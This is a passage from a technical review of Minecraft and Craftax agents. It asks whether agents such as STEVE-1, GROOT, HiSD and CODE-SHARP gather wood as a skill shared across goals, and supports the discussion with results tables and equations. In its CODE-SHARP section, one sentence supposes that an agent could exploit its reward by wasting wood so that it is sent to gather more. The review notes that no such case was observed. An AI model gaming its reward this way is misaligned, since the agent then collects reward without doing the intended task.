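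STEVE-1 reuses VPT's tree-chopping skill in a sense, since the skill carried over to a new agent with a new input. This is weaker evidence that one skill serves several goals, because "chop a tree" was itself the goal in the tests, and nothing shows whether the agent would chop the same way when the goal is a bed or a chest. The skill is at least available for such goals if someone asks for it first.

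### Asked for planks, with no wood

Lifshitz and colleagues tried that with two longer tasks, making planks and building a tower, using video clips as goals. In one condition, the agent saw only the clip of the final task. In the other, it first saw a clip of someone gathering the materials, wood for the planks or dirt for the tower. After 1,500 steps (75 seconds), the clip of the final task replaced it. Giving an agent its goals one after another is called prompt chaining.

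The agent's success rate at making planks and building a tower was close to zero when it was given only the final goal. With the chain of prompts, the rate rose to 70 per cent for planks and 50 per cent for the tower.

The chained runs rule out the simplest explanation for the failures, that STEVE-1 can't do the later step. The agent began collecting logs at once and quickly turned them into planks when the clip changed. It could do both steps and had enough time for them, but it didn't start with the first when the goal mentioned only the second. STEVE-1 therefore clearly fails the test for unprompted gathering on these two tasks.

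A prompt chain works much like a policy sketch. In both, someone who already knows that planks need wood lists "get wood" before the step for making planks. With a prompt chain, however, one network carries out both steps, and the list can be written after training.

The 200-step limit probably explains most of the failure. In the example above, only the last 110 steps have planks as their goal, and by then the player has the log. This will be typical, because with goals 15 to 200 steps ahead, the average distance from a training frame to its goal is about 67 steps, or just over three seconds. Hitting a tree until it yields a log takes 60 steps, not counting the walk there. Proficient players take about 970 steps to get from a new world to a crafting table, which comes only a little after planks. So the network has trained on thousands of examples of the last few seconds before people make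 planks, when they mostly open the inventory and move the mouse, but on hardly any examples of what people do when they want planks and have no wood.

Lifshitz and colleagues agree that the agent wasn't trained for tasks longer than 200 steps. When they raised the limit to 300 and 400 steps, the agent did worse on short tasks such as collecting wood and dirt. They attribute this to distant goals being noisier labels, since what a player does 20 seconds before making planks may have nothing to do with planks. They suspect that a higher limit would help with long tasks, but they compared the limits only on short ones.

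STEVE-1 did carry out some prerequisites without a prompt when they fit inside the limit. When the researchers asked for a log by showing it someone looking up and punching a tree, a version with less training often looked up where it stood and punched the air. A version with more training first walked over to a tree without being told to. This is a very small example of an agent supplying a missing step, but it suggests that the network can learn to do so when the whole sequence fits into ten seconds.

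With one exception, STEVE-1 failed when given only the final goal. After 60 million frames of training, it sometimes collected logs and then built a small tower when shown only the clip of the tower. The researchers think this is because the tower in the clip was made of logs. If so, the clip also served as a prompt for wood, and the agent may have responded to the logs on the screen without having learned what a tower requires. This is plausible because the chained runs used dirt, and an agent that needed only some building material could have dug up the ground beneath it. A clip of a stone or dirt tower would help test the explanation, which would be wrong if the agent still fetched logs.

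### What the agent collects when asked for something else

Lifshitz and colleagues also counted how much of each item the agent collected when the request was unrelated to that item. These counts are the closest thing to a test of goal-independent gathering in any of the systems so far. The table gives the average amount of dirt collected per two-and-a-half-minute episode, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

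| Request | Dirt collected |
|---|---|
| Break a flower | 0.7 (−0.2 to 1.6) |
| Collect seeds | 2.7 (0.9 to 4.5) |
| Dig as far as possible | 3.9 (2.8 to 5.0) |
| Get dirt | 9.2 (5.7 to 12.7) |
| A longer request that mentions dirt and digging several times | 26.7 (19.9 to 33.5) |

An agent looking for flowers picks up almost no dirt. An agent looking for seeds picks up more, though much of it is probably by accident. Seeds come from breaking grass, and Baker and colleagues had noticed with their own agent that it is easy to miss the grass and hit the ground.

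Wood is a more interesting material than dirt, which players seldom need except for building. VPT collects wood by habit, so one would expect surplus gathering to show there. Yet under unrelated requests, such as breaking a flower, STEVE-1 collected fewer logs than VPT does with no goal at all. The researchers ran only ten episodes for each request, but they saw the same pattern with other items. Leaves were a partial exception, as a manual review of the videos showed that the agent broke wood more than leaves. This is weak evidence about hoarding because the two are parts of the same tree.

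So a goal both adds to VPT's habits and makes the agent gather less wood than it usually would. One could take this as a sign of good training, because an agent on its way to a flower doesn't need logs.

The planks experiment makes that reading less plausible, because there the agent needed logs and still didn't collect them. Guidance may explain both results. In the training recordings, players aren't chopping trees just before they pick a flower or make planks. Either goal therefore makes chopping less likely than it is by default, and guidance multiplies the difference. If so, STEVE-1 both avoids surplus gathering and fails to gather what it needs because it does very little besides what players do just before the scene in the goal clip.

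An easy way to check whether guidance suppresses the habit would be to give the agent the planks clip with $\lambda$ at 0 and at several higher values. If it does, the agent should collect more logs on the way to planks when $\lambda$ is low, even though a direct request for wood works best when $\lambda$ is high.

### Trained policies of 2025 and 2026

Agents that play Minecraft have become far more capable since STEVE-1, but many of them reason in words. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model that can write out its reasoning as it plays. When such an agent fetches wood, it may be drawing on text about the game that Gemini was trained on. Two other recent agents are more comparable with STEVE-1 because they choose actions from what is on the screen, without a written plan.

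The first is CrossHA, from *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*. It is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on Minecraft recordings and then by reinforcement learning on 30 tasks. At each step it can choose actions ranging from single key presses to broader commands such as "move forward" or "approach" an object. In the last stage of training, the agent earns a reward only for completing the task, minus a small penalty for the length of its output. This is close to the kind of reward needed to test whether an agent gathers unprompted.

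The developers tested it on more than 800 tasks from the benchmark in *OpenHA* (2025). The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Agent | Mining blocks | Killing creatures | Crafting items | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| CrossHA | 40.0 | 45.1 | 78.8 | 54.6 |

CrossHA's crafting score measures how well the agent handles menus. It doesn't show whether the agent would gather materials unprompted if it started with an empty inventory. The agent is about twice as good at crafting as at mining, which would be strange if every crafting task began with a trip to a tree or a mine. An enchanting table requires diamonds and obsidian, which take a long time to get, yet the agent starts by opening the recipe book and setting it to show only the items it can make right now. It then picks out the table and moves it to the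 inventory, so the materials must have been there already.

The second agent, Dreamer 4, does start with nothing. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, it learned from about 2,500 hours of the contractors' recordings and never played the real game during training. It used the recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts what the screen will show after each action, and then practised inside the model's predictions. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings.

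Dreamer 4 gets its goals on the way to a diamond through a chain of 25 prompts in a fixed order, starting with a request for ten logs. Later prompts request a total of 28 planks, which take only seven logs to make. The three extra logs come from the people who wrote the chain, who may have meant them as furnace fuel, since none of the prompts request coal.

The same experiments include a version that receives no task. Like Dreamer 4, it starts from the world model, but it only imitates players and doesn't practise in the model's predictions. The table compares it with a version that differs mainly in receiving the 25 requests, and with Dreamer 4. The figures are percentages of hour-long games in which each agent obtained the item.

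| Item | No task, imitation only | 25 requests, imitation only | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Without requests, the first agent got wood in 93 per cent of games. Requests mainly made it faster, cutting the average time to the first log from 5.4 minutes to 1.2. They made a much bigger difference further along the tech tree, where the agent almost never reached an iron pickaxe without them.

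So the published results cover an agent with no goal and an agent with a goal for every step, but not the case in between, in which Dreamer 4 would be asked for a pickaxe at the start and given no further goals. Its training gives some reason to expect that it would struggle. It learned by imitation which actions go with which task from stretches of play no more than 256 frames long, or about 13 seconds, not much longer than STEVE-1's ten. Its practice in the world model could in principle reach further, because the agent learns to estimate rewards that lie beyond the end of each practice run. But every step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997. After the 970 steps that a good player needs for a crafting table, 5 per cent of the reward is left, and after the 24,000 steps to a diamond there is effectively nothing. Even a tiny reward could steer the agent if the network estimated it accurately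 enough, because the learning rule uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much.

Dreamer 4 might still do better than STEVE-1 with only a final goal, because it doesn't use guidance and may be freer to fall back on the players' habits, but its success would be harder to interpret. The version with no task already makes a wooden pickaxe in 77 per cent of hour-long games, so a similar rate on request wouldn't show that the agent was gathering wood for the sake of the pickaxe. To show that, the request would have to raise the rate clearly above 77 per cent or lead the agent to collect its first log a few minutes earlier.

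## Gathering skills found in recorded play

In policy sketches and Plan4MC, people defined getting wood as a skill before training began. STEVE-1 has no predefined skills, but its training picks goals at random moments, so a goal may fall halfway through chopping a tree. GROOT, skill boundary detection and HiSD use different methods to find skills in recorded play without naming them in advance, and all three produce something recognisable as gathering. However, this is a pattern in the recordings, and it can appear even when the player that made them had no learned gathering skill.

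### Gathering clips in GROOT's goal space

In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an agent that takes a video clip as its goal and tries to do what the player in the clip did. They cut the contractors' recordings that Baker and colleagues had collected into pieces of 128 frames (6.4 seconds), regardless of what the player was doing. An encoder network turns each piece into an embedding, and a policy network is trained to predict the player's actions from that embedding and the frames so far. STEVE-1 uses MineCLIP's embeddings, but GROOT learns its own, so its training determines which activities get similar embeddings.

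The encoder could make the policy's job easy by packing every detail of the clip into the embedding, which would make a poor goal in a new place. Training therefore minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\sum_t -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_{1:t}, g) \;+\; 0.01 \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( q(g \mid s_{0:T}) \,\|\, p(g \mid s_{0:t}) \big).$$

The first term is the policy's error in predicting the actions $a_t$, given the frames $s$ and the embedding $g$. In the second term, $q$ is the encoder, which takes the whole clip as input, and $p$ is a similar network that predicts the embedding from the frames up to step $t$. This term is a penalty that grows when the embedding contains information that can't be predicted from those earlier frames. Suppose a player with an axe stands in front of a tree and may either chop it or walk past. The embedding has to convey which of these happens, but it doesn't need to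 describe the tree, because the frames already show it. In a test with ten episodes, GROOT collected about 1.5 times as much wood with the penalty as without it.

To see what the encoder had learned, Cai and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of its embeddings of clips from seven activities, including chopping trees, mining ores, harvesting crops and hunting animals. They found the clips through the game's event log, which they had not used in training. A tree-chopping clip, for example, was the 128 frames before a player broke an oak or birch log. Before the encoder was trained, the activities were mixed together. Afterwards, the clips formed clusters by activity, including one for chopping trees. Some clips still appeared among those of other activities, which Cai and colleagues attributed to similar movements, such as the repeated attacks used in both chopping trees and harvesting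 crops.

Gathering wood emerges as something like a distinct skill, even though nobody named it. The clips are so short that this skill will almost certainly be shared across goals. A player who wants a bed and a player who wants a pickaxe look much the same during the six seconds before a log breaks, and the encoder receives only those six seconds, so it has little chance to learn two kinds of chopping. The "get wood" module in policy sketches similarly had no access to the task.

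Cai and colleagues also joined a clip of tree-chopping to one of hunting. The embedding of the joined clip lay between the clusters for the two activities. Given this clip as a goal, GROOT collected wood in a forest and killed animals on a plain, with about 60 per cent of the success it had when given a clip of only one activity. The agent could therefore pursue wood as one of two goals when it was near trees, but it still needed a clip of someone chopping.

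GROOT's benchmark results are now dated. Human judges compared videos of several agents on 30 tasks, and their ratings implied that GROOT would beat the best version of STEVE-1 about 70 per cent of the time. Human players were rated far above both.

### Cutting where a prediction fails

Cutting recordings into pieces of a fixed length often puts the end of one activity and the start of another in the same piece. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstration Videos* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed skill boundary detection, which cuts recordings where the player changes activity. VPT, which receives no goal, predicts each action in a recording from the frames before it. While the player keeps chopping, the next action is easy to predict. If the player then notices a sheep and turns toward it, VPT's error jumps, because nothing in the earlier frames showed that the player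 wanted wool.

The method places a boundary at step $t$ when

$$-\log P(a_t \mid o_{b:t}) - \bar{\ell} > 18,$$

where $o_{b:t}$ are the frames since the last boundary, $a_t$ is what the player actually did, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average error since that boundary. It then clears VPT's memory and starts again from there. Deng and colleagues chose the threshold of 18 partly to get segments of a reasonable length, and moving it by half a point either way made little difference to the results.

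They also proved that errors should be larger at a change of skill, under three assumptions: players seldom switch skills, they usually take actions that are likely under the current skill, and when they switch, they do something unlikely under the old one. The last assumption can fail. A player who goes from chopping for planks to chopping for a house has changed plans without doing anything unexpected, so the method would treat the chopping as one continuous stretch.

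That is a drawback for dividing up plans but helps in finding shared gathering skills. VPT serves as InfoBot's default policy, and the cuts resemble InfoBot's decision states. If many goals begin with gathering wood, VPT will predict that a new player walks to a tree, and there should be no cut until the goals require different actions.

Crafting is harder to detect in this way because it involves no abrupt change in how the player moves the mouse. Deng and colleagues therefore added an optional second signal from the game's event log. When the same event occurs several times in a row, only the last one counts as a boundary. If a player breaks four logs and then makes a crafting table, the boundary falls at the fourth log. This is sensible, but a rule written by people then marks the end of gathering, so only the version that uses prediction errors alone tests whether gathering emerges without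 such a rule.

With both signals, the method cut about 1,000 hours of recordings into 130,000 segments averaging 26 seconds each. Ten people each looked at 50 segments and judged that 54 per cent showed a clear, separate activity, 34 per cent were acceptable and 12 per cent could have been cut better. The method also produced too many short segments during fights.

### Better cuts or better lengths

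Deng and colleagues retrained GROOT on the new segments and tested it on 12 short tasks, and its scores rose by an average of 64 per cent. Six of the tasks involve gathering. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, states that the agent held an iron pickaxe in all six, so none required it to make a tool first. In one of the two wood tasks the agent starts in a forest, and in the other it starts on a plain and has to find a tree.

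The table compares four ways of cutting the recordings. The random cuts in the second column produce roughly the same mix of segment lengths as skill boundary detection, but their positions don't depend on what the player is doing. Figures with a per cent sign are success rates, and the others are average rewards.

| Task | Fixed length | Random cuts, similar lengths | Prediction errors only | Errors and event log |
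|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, from a forest | 76% | 96% | 95% | 90% |
| Wood, from a plain | 19% | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| Seagrass | 34% | 43% | 63% | 51% |
| Stone | 21.7 | 24.8 | 25.8 | 26.8 |
| Dirt | 14.5 | 15.5 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| Grass | 9.5 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 25.4 |

Cutting the recordings in the right place helped a good deal for seagrass but hardly mattered for wood. In the forest, random cuts of suitable lengths did as well as cuts at prediction errors, and the gap on the plain is small enough to be chance with about 100 attempts each. The better wood scores are therefore poor evidence that the method had found where a wood-gathering skill starts and ends. The fixed-length pieces may have been too short to include both the walk to the tree and the chopping.

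VPT's scores are another reason for caution. Without a goal, it got wood in 73 per cent of attempts starting in the forest and 33 per cent of those starting on the plain. The original GROOT, given a clip of wood-gathering as its goal, got wood in 76 and 19 per cent. Since VPT can pass this test without a goal, the test partly measures the habits of the recorded players.

STEVE-1 also improved after retraining, by an average of 52 per cent over the 12 tasks. Its success rate rose from 80 to 84 per cent for wood in the forest, from 57 to 68 per cent for wood on the plain, and from 19 to 48 per cent for seagrass. It did not improve with stone or dirt. The retrained version had also learned from a different set of recordings, which suited the tests better, so the new cuts may not account for all of the improvement.

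Deng and colleagues then put the retrained STEVE-1 into JARVIS-1, where a vision-language model makes the plan and STEVE-1 carries it out. Success rose from 92 to 97 per cent on wooden items, from 90 to 91 per cent on stone items and from 33 to 35 per cent on iron items. The planner determines when to get wood, so these gains come from STEVE-1 carrying out requests more reliably.

### Giving the segments labels

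Skill boundary detection does not label its segments, so it does not determine whether two stretches of chopping in different recordings are the same skill. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) describes HiSD, a method that does. HiSD needs only the frames of the recordings, whereas option-critic learned its options from rewards. HiSD gives every frame a skill number from 1 to $K$, then looks for recurring sequences of skills.

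The numbering step is a form of optimal transport, a family of methods for matching two sets of things at the lowest total cost. Here the two sets are the $n$ frames of a recording and the $K$ skills. The method fills in a table $\Gamma$, in which each entry is the amount of a frame that goes to a skill, by solving

$$\min_{\Gamma} \; \langle C, \Gamma \rangle + \eta\, \mathcal{R}_{\text{temp}}(\Gamma) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\Gamma^{\top}\mathbf{1}_n \,\|\, q\big).$$

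The entries of $C$ measure how poorly each frame fits each skill, so the first term favours skills that match what is on the screen. The second term penalises labels that change from one frame to the next. The expression $\Gamma^{\top}\mathbf{1}_n$ gives the total amount of the recording assigned to each skill, and the third term penalises totals that are far from a reference distribution $q$. The weights of the second and third terms are set by $\eta$ and $\lambda$. Each frame is then labelled with the skill that has the largest share of that frame.

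Because the third term is only a penalty, a skill can take up most of a recording or be missing from it, and skills can come in any order. This suits crafting worlds, where collecting wood fills more frames than most other activities. The second term helps with frames that are ambiguous on their own. In Minecraft, a player walking toward a tree may see the same thing as one walking toward stone. HiSD can label the walk by what comes before and after it, so walking to the tree can become part of the skill of getting wood.

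Harvey and colleagues found that HiSD gave the same label to collecting wood from different directions and in different places on the map. This is closer to a shared unit than anything skill boundary detection provides. But the researchers have to choose the number of labels, $K$, and one label too many can split one kind of gathering into two. In one set of recordings that contained only wood and stone collection, the labels' fit scored 72 per cent with $K=2$ and 40 per cent with $K=3$.

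### How "wood, table, pickaxe" becomes one subroutine

HiSD next shortens each run of identical labels to a single symbol, so 20 frames of wood and 200 frames of wood both become "wood". It joins the episodes into one long sequence, with a marker between them, and passes it to an older algorithm called Sequitur. In 1997, Nevill-Manning and Witten, in *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences*, designed Sequitur to find repeated phrases in any sequence of symbols, such as text or music. It replaces each repeated phrase with a new symbol and enforces two rules:

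- No pair of neighbouring symbols may occur more than once. If one does, a new symbol replaces both occurrences.
- Every new symbol must occur at least twice. If one occurs only once, Sequitur removes it and puts its contents back.

The table traces Sequitur through three episodes, separated by slashes. In the first, the player gets wood, makes a table and a pickaxe, and mines stone. In the second, the player makes the same pickaxe and then gets more wood. The third ends when the player makes the pickaxe.

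| Sequitur has just read | Sequence before the change | What Sequitur does | Sequence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Table" in episode 2 | wood table pickaxe stone / wood table | Replaces "wood table" with A | A pickaxe stone / A |
| "Pickaxe" in episode 2 | A pickaxe stone / A pickaxe | Replaces "A pickaxe" with B | B stone / B |
| The same symbol | B stone / B | Removes A, which now occurs only inside B | B stone / B |
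| The end of episode 3 | B stone / B wood / wood table pickaxe | Replaces the last three symbols with B, in similar steps | B stone / B wood / B |

B now stands for "wood, table, pickaxe". The pair "/ B" occurs twice in the last sequence, and the original algorithm would replace it with another symbol. Harvey and colleagues prohibit symbols that contain the marker, since the end of one episode has nothing to do with the start of the next. In a longer set of recordings, B could become part of a larger subroutine, such as one for a stone pickaxe. Each episode then forms a tree, with the full episode at the top, subroutines such as B in the middle and single skills such as "wood" at the bottom.

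Sequitur's output is a compressed record of what happened. It can reproduce only the input sequence, and it contains no information about why the player needed a table.

### Segmentation and reuse scores

For Craftax, Harvey and colleagues used a planner, a program that searches for an efficient way to reach a goal, to generate 500 episodes for each of four sets of tasks. They simplified the game by showing the whole map and removing monsters and hunger. For Minecraft, they used 500 episodes in which VPT collected two blocks of stone, ending each episode once it had done so. To score the results, a program worked out the correct labels from inventory changes and the game's logs. For Minecraft, it used either 44 detailed skills or 14 broader ones, which put all kinds of wood log under one label.

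They compared HiSD with two earlier methods that learn from actions as well as frames. Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, trained a network to divide a demonstration into segments and give each a code from which a policy can reproduce the player's actions. The method must be given a maximum number of segments and a typical segment length. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Decomposition with Ordered Memory Policy Network*, built OMPN, which uses several levels of memory, one for each level of subtask, to imitate demonstrations. A change in a higher level indicates that a subtask has ended.

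The first three columns of figures give the average percentage overlap with the correct labels. For each skill, overlap is the number of frames that both sets of labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one set assigns to it. The last three columns give the number of different trees the 500 episodes produced, except for CompILE, which builds no trees.

| Recordings | HiSD overlap | OMPN overlap | CompILE overlap | Trees from correct labels | HiSD trees | OMPN trees |
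|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone, twice each, any order | 63 | 75 | 76 | 9 | 9 | 499 |
| Stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66 | 30 | 45 | 1 | 36 | 500 |
| Stone pickaxe, varied order | 59 | 27 | 32 | 7 | 47 | 500 |
| Six different goals | 62 | 49 | 56 | 5 | 13 | 391 |
| Minecraft, 44 skills | 31 | 14 | 6 | 293 | 500 | 500 |
| Minecraft, 14 skills | 38 | 14 | 6 | 151 | 500 | 500 |

HiSD did worse than the other two methods on the simplest task and better on the rest, although they also received the correct order of the subtasks. The Minecraft comparison is less even because Harvey and colleagues tuned HiSD with an automatic search but configured the other methods by hand, since those were too slow to tune automatically.

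The recordings with six goals are the most relevant to reuse, since the same skill has to appear under different goals. When labels were matched to the correct skills separately in each episode, HiSD had an overlap of 71 per cent and CompILE 70. When each label had to mean the same skill in all episodes, HiSD fell to 53 per cent and CompILE to 41. CompILE was about as good as HiSD at dividing up an episode but worse at giving wood-gathering the same label from one episode to another.

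The 500 Minecraft episodes all lead to the same two blocks of stone, yet each has a different tree. Even the correct labels give 151 or 293 different trees, because VPT wanders and takes unnecessary actions. HiSD adds further errors, which Sequitur cannot handle. If one brief error puts "dirt" between "wood" and "table", the pair no longer matches. Different trees may still share a branch, so these counts do not rule out some shared subroutines, but Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that the noise prevents reuse.

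### Learning to craft a wooden pickaxe

If the discovered skills are real units, a new agent should be able to learn with them. Harvey and colleagues turned each skill into an option by training a network to copy the player's actions in the segments with that skill's label. This step does require recordings of the actions. They made each subroutine an option that runs its parts in order. A higher-level agent then learned by reinforcement which options or single actions to use to make a wooden pickaxe in Craftax, with a reward only for the finished pickaxe.

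Over ten runs, the agent with HiSD's subroutines came close to the maximum reward of 1 within about 30,000 steps. It did about as well as an agent whose subroutines came from the correct labels. An agent with CompILE's skills reached about 0.7, and one with only single actions never solved the task.

When all 500 episodes were available for training the options, the subroutines mainly affected speed. An agent with HiSD's skills but no subroutines learned more slowly than the agent with both, but each scored 0.97 after 100,000 steps. With only 200 episodes, the agent with subroutines scored 0.11 and the one without them scored 0.84. A subroutine runs several skills in a row, so one unreliable skill can make it fail.

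Harvey and colleagues also tested agents on collecting a log in Minecraft. The agent with HiSD's subroutines succeeded half the time, while agents with skills from the correct labels always succeeded.

The pickaxe agent gathers wood even though it is rewarded only for the pickaxe. But if one of its options already covers every step from gathering wood to making the pickaxe, the agent only has to choose that option and doesn't need to discover that a pickaxe requires wood. This is easier than the search Andreas and colleagues gave their agent when they removed the sketches, because that agent had to put "get wood" in the right place in the sequence.

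### A wood skill without a learner

The main objection to reading these results as evidence of shared skills is that the recorded players already gathered materials before crafting, because a crafting world requires it. Sequitur keeps any sequence that occurs at least twice, and "wood, table, pickaxe" will recur in the play of anyone who makes pickaxes. Sequitur keeps the sequence whether the repetitions come from one player with several goals or from several players with one goal each.

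The planner in the Craftax recordings works out its route by search and has no trained network, so it has no learned skill that could serve several goals. HiSD still finds a wood skill in the planner's episodes. It would also find one in recordings of two separate networks that had each learned to walk to a tree.

One reply is that Harvey and colleagues set out to find structure in demonstrations and never claimed to have found it inside the demonstrator. A stronger reply is that the method can create shared skills in a new agent, even though it doesn't detect them in the demonstrator. Once all the "wood" segments have trained a single option, the new agent uses one gathering skill wherever it calls that option. As with policy sketches, the sharing comes from the design, but here an algorithm produced the list of skills.

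None of this tests for gathering that the goal doesn't require. Most of the recordings come from tasks that need wood, and HiSD shortens runs, so a player who takes three logs and one who takes thirty both produce the symbol "wood". A better test would apply HiSD to recordings of a trained agent with many goals, some of which need no wood, and keep the length of each run.

One agent already shows a hint of surplus gathering. Cai and colleagues included in their comparisons the version of VPT trained by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. They remark that it began by looking for trees wherever they placed it. They give no counts, and the agent takes no instructions, so it could not have been told that the task had changed.

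## CODE-SHARP: gathering as a prerequisite that other skills call

Unlike HiSD and similar methods, which learn from recordings of players who already gather wood, CODE-SHARP starts without recordings. A language model reads the source code of a crafting world and writes small programs that each define a skill. A single neural network learns to carry out all the skills by reinforcement learning. Of the 96 skills in an archive from *CODE-SHARP*, by Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 61 depend on the same skill for mining wood. The programs determine when the agent needs wood and how much, and the network that mines it never receives the goal that the wood is for.

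### Skills written as programs

Each program has a success condition and an ordered list of requirements. A requirement pairs a condition with an earlier skill that can satisfy it. For a stone pickaxe, the agent needs at least one piece each of wood and stone, and a crafting table nearby. The program pairs these with the skills for mining wood, mining stone and placing a table.

When the agent gets a target, a recursive rule finds the part of the task it can work on right now. Let $c_1, \dots, c_m$ be the conditions of a skill $\sigma$, in order, and let $u_i$ be the skill paired with $c_i$. In state $s$, the rule gives

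$$T(\sigma, s) = \begin{cases} T(u_i, s) & \text{if } c_i \text{ is the first condition that fails in } s, \\ \sigma & \text{if all the conditions hold.} \end{cases}$$

If the agent has no wood, the rule moves from the stone pickaxe to mining wood, then checks what mining wood requires, and so on until it reaches a skill whose conditions all hold. This is called the active skill. The system reapplies the rule at every game step, so the active skill can change as soon as the situation does. Plan4MC also works backward from a goal, but through a fixed graph.

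### From an empty inventory to a stone pickaxe

The table shows how the rule applies to the programs in the archive. A crafting table uses two pieces of wood, each pickaxe uses one, and the stone pickaxe also uses a piece of stone. Each chain is for an agent that starts out of sight of any tree, places its crafting table beside the first tree it finds, and has stone nearby. The last skill in each chain is the active one.

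| Stage | Chain of skills | The stage ends when the agent has | Wood left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stone pickaxe → mine wood → find tree | A tree within two blocks | 0 |
| 2 | Stone pickaxe → mine wood | One piece of wood | 1 |
| 3 | Stone pickaxe → mine stone → wooden pickaxe → place table → mine wood | A second piece of wood | 2 |
| 4 | Stone pickaxe → mine stone → wooden pickaxe → place table | A table | 0 |
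| 5 | Stone pickaxe → mine wood | One piece of wood | 1 |
| 6 | Stone pickaxe → mine stone → wooden pickaxe | A wooden pickaxe | 0 |
| 7 | Stone pickaxe → mine wood | One piece of wood | 1 |
| 8 | Stone pickaxe → mine stone → find stone | Stone within two blocks | 1 |
| 9 | Stone pickaxe → mine stone | One piece of stone | 1 |
| 10 | Stone pickaxe | A stone pickaxe | 0 |

The agent switches to mining wood four times, in stages 2, 3, 5 and 7. In stage 2, it mines a piece because the stone pickaxe needs one, but uses that piece for the table. In stage 3, it mines another because the table needs two. In stages 5 and 7, it has just used its last wood, so the first condition for the stone pickaxe fails again.

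If the stone is far from the table, the agent reaches stage 10 with the right materials but no table nearby. A new table takes two pieces of wood and the agent has one, so under the rule it looks for a tree. If it returns to the trees where it left the first table, it can make the pickaxe immediately. If it finds other trees first, it mines a piece, builds a second table, and then has to mine another piece for the pickaxe, for a total of six pieces of wood instead of four.

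### The network gets the skill and not the goal

The network's inputs are the state of the game and an encoding of the active skill's name. Between stages 2 and 3, the reason for mining wood changes but the name stays the same, so the network keeps chopping. The network would receive the same name if the goal were a torch or an iron sword.

The "get wood" module in policy sketches worked the same way, except that Andreas and colleagues used a separate network for each name. With one network for everything, mining wood and mining stone can also share more basic abilities, such as walking around obstacles. However, the separation from the goal is slightly less strict, because the network's 128-step memory includes the names of recently active skills, which might carry some information about the goal.

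CODE-SHARP therefore passes the reuse test by construction. The language model's instructions give mining two pieces of wood as an example of a skill that is not new if the archive already has one for mining wood.

Much as in Plan4MC, the system as a whole gathers wood unprompted, but the network only follows an instruction to mine it. The programs encode the fact that pickaxes require wood, which the language model got largely from the source code. When Bornemann and colleagues withheld the code, the language model used Minecraft's recipes instead, which differ from those in Craftax, and never produced working skills for iron tools. The average success rate over Craftax-Classic's 22 achievements fell from 73 to 62 per cent.

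### How much wood the agent gathers

The agent stops gathering when it has the amount specified in the program. Once it has one piece of wood for a pickaxe or two for a table, the rule activates another skill.

The reward also gives the agent little reason to stock up. The agent earns a reward only for completing the active skill, so it gets nothing for picking up a spare log while looking for stone. It may also miss a later reward, because the rule won't send it to gather wood it already has. In principle, an agent could exploit this by wasting wood so that it would be sent for more, but nothing in the published results suggests that this happened.

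Any surplus is more likely to come from the programs. The language model can revise a program after the agent has tried it. One of its instructions is to adjust the numbers so that the agent gathers enough the first time. Suppose it raised the wood requirement for the stone pickaxe from one to four, the total that the agent needs. Since the system checks the requirement at every step, the agent would top up to four after placing the table and again after making the wooden pickaxe, gathering seven pieces in total and finishing with three left over. A revision replaces the old version if it succeeds more often, so one that produced a surplus could easily be kept if the extra gathering took little time. Another instruction tells the model to remove requirements that distract from the goal, which works against a surplus.

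A skill's program can also require wood when the game's rules do not. In the archive, the sleeping skill requires that no skeleton is nearby. If there is one, the agent has to kill it, which requires a sword, and the sword requires wood. An agent whose goal is to sleep may therefore gather wood first.

Swords account for much of the archive's dependence on wood. Nine skills call the wood skill directly, and another 52 need it through a chain of other skills. Of these 61 skills, 36 take place in the Gnomish Mines, an underground level that the agent can enter only after killing eight monsters on the level above. The program for killing those monsters requires a sword, but the one for killing a zombie does not, so the language model seems to have added the requirement because a sword would help. By comparison, only ten skills depend on mining stone, seven of them directly.

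### Keeping easy gathering from dominating training

If most targets begin with wood, an agent that practises random targets will keep mining a lot of wood long after it has mastered the skill. Choosing hard targets more often doesn't solve this, because every attempt at an iron pickaxe also starts with wood. Bornemann and colleagues use two methods to shift training toward the harder steps.

The first is to scale the reward for a skill by its success rate $\rho$:

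$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{\rho + \epsilon},\ 10\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the agent almost always succeeds at mining wood, it earns about 1 for doing so. If it makes an iron pickaxe in 5 per cent of attempts, it earns 10 for each one. The agent may still mine just as much wood, but the wood has less influence on what it learns.

The second method, opportunistic sampling, affects what the agent does next. After it completes a target, or goes 200 steps without progress, it gets a new one in the same world and keeps its inventory. The new target is more likely to be one for which it already has something rare. Each possible target $j$ gets the weight

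$$B_j = \prod_{k} \frac{1}{\rho_k + \epsilon},$$

where the product covers the prerequisite skills whose conditions already hold. Suppose the agent is carrying wood, stone, coal and iron, and its success rates for mining them are 100, 100, 50 and 10 per cent. The iron pickaxe gets a weight of about $1/(0.5 \times 0.1) = 20$. A torch, which needs only wood and coal, gets about 2. The agent is therefore ten times as likely to practise using its iron, and it doesn't have to start again from wood.

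On a set of long tasks described below, the full system scored 50.6. Removing opportunistic sampling lowered the score to 31.9, and also removing reward scaling lowered it to 21.2. When each target also began in a new episode, so the agent could not build on what it had already collected, the score fell to 13.5.

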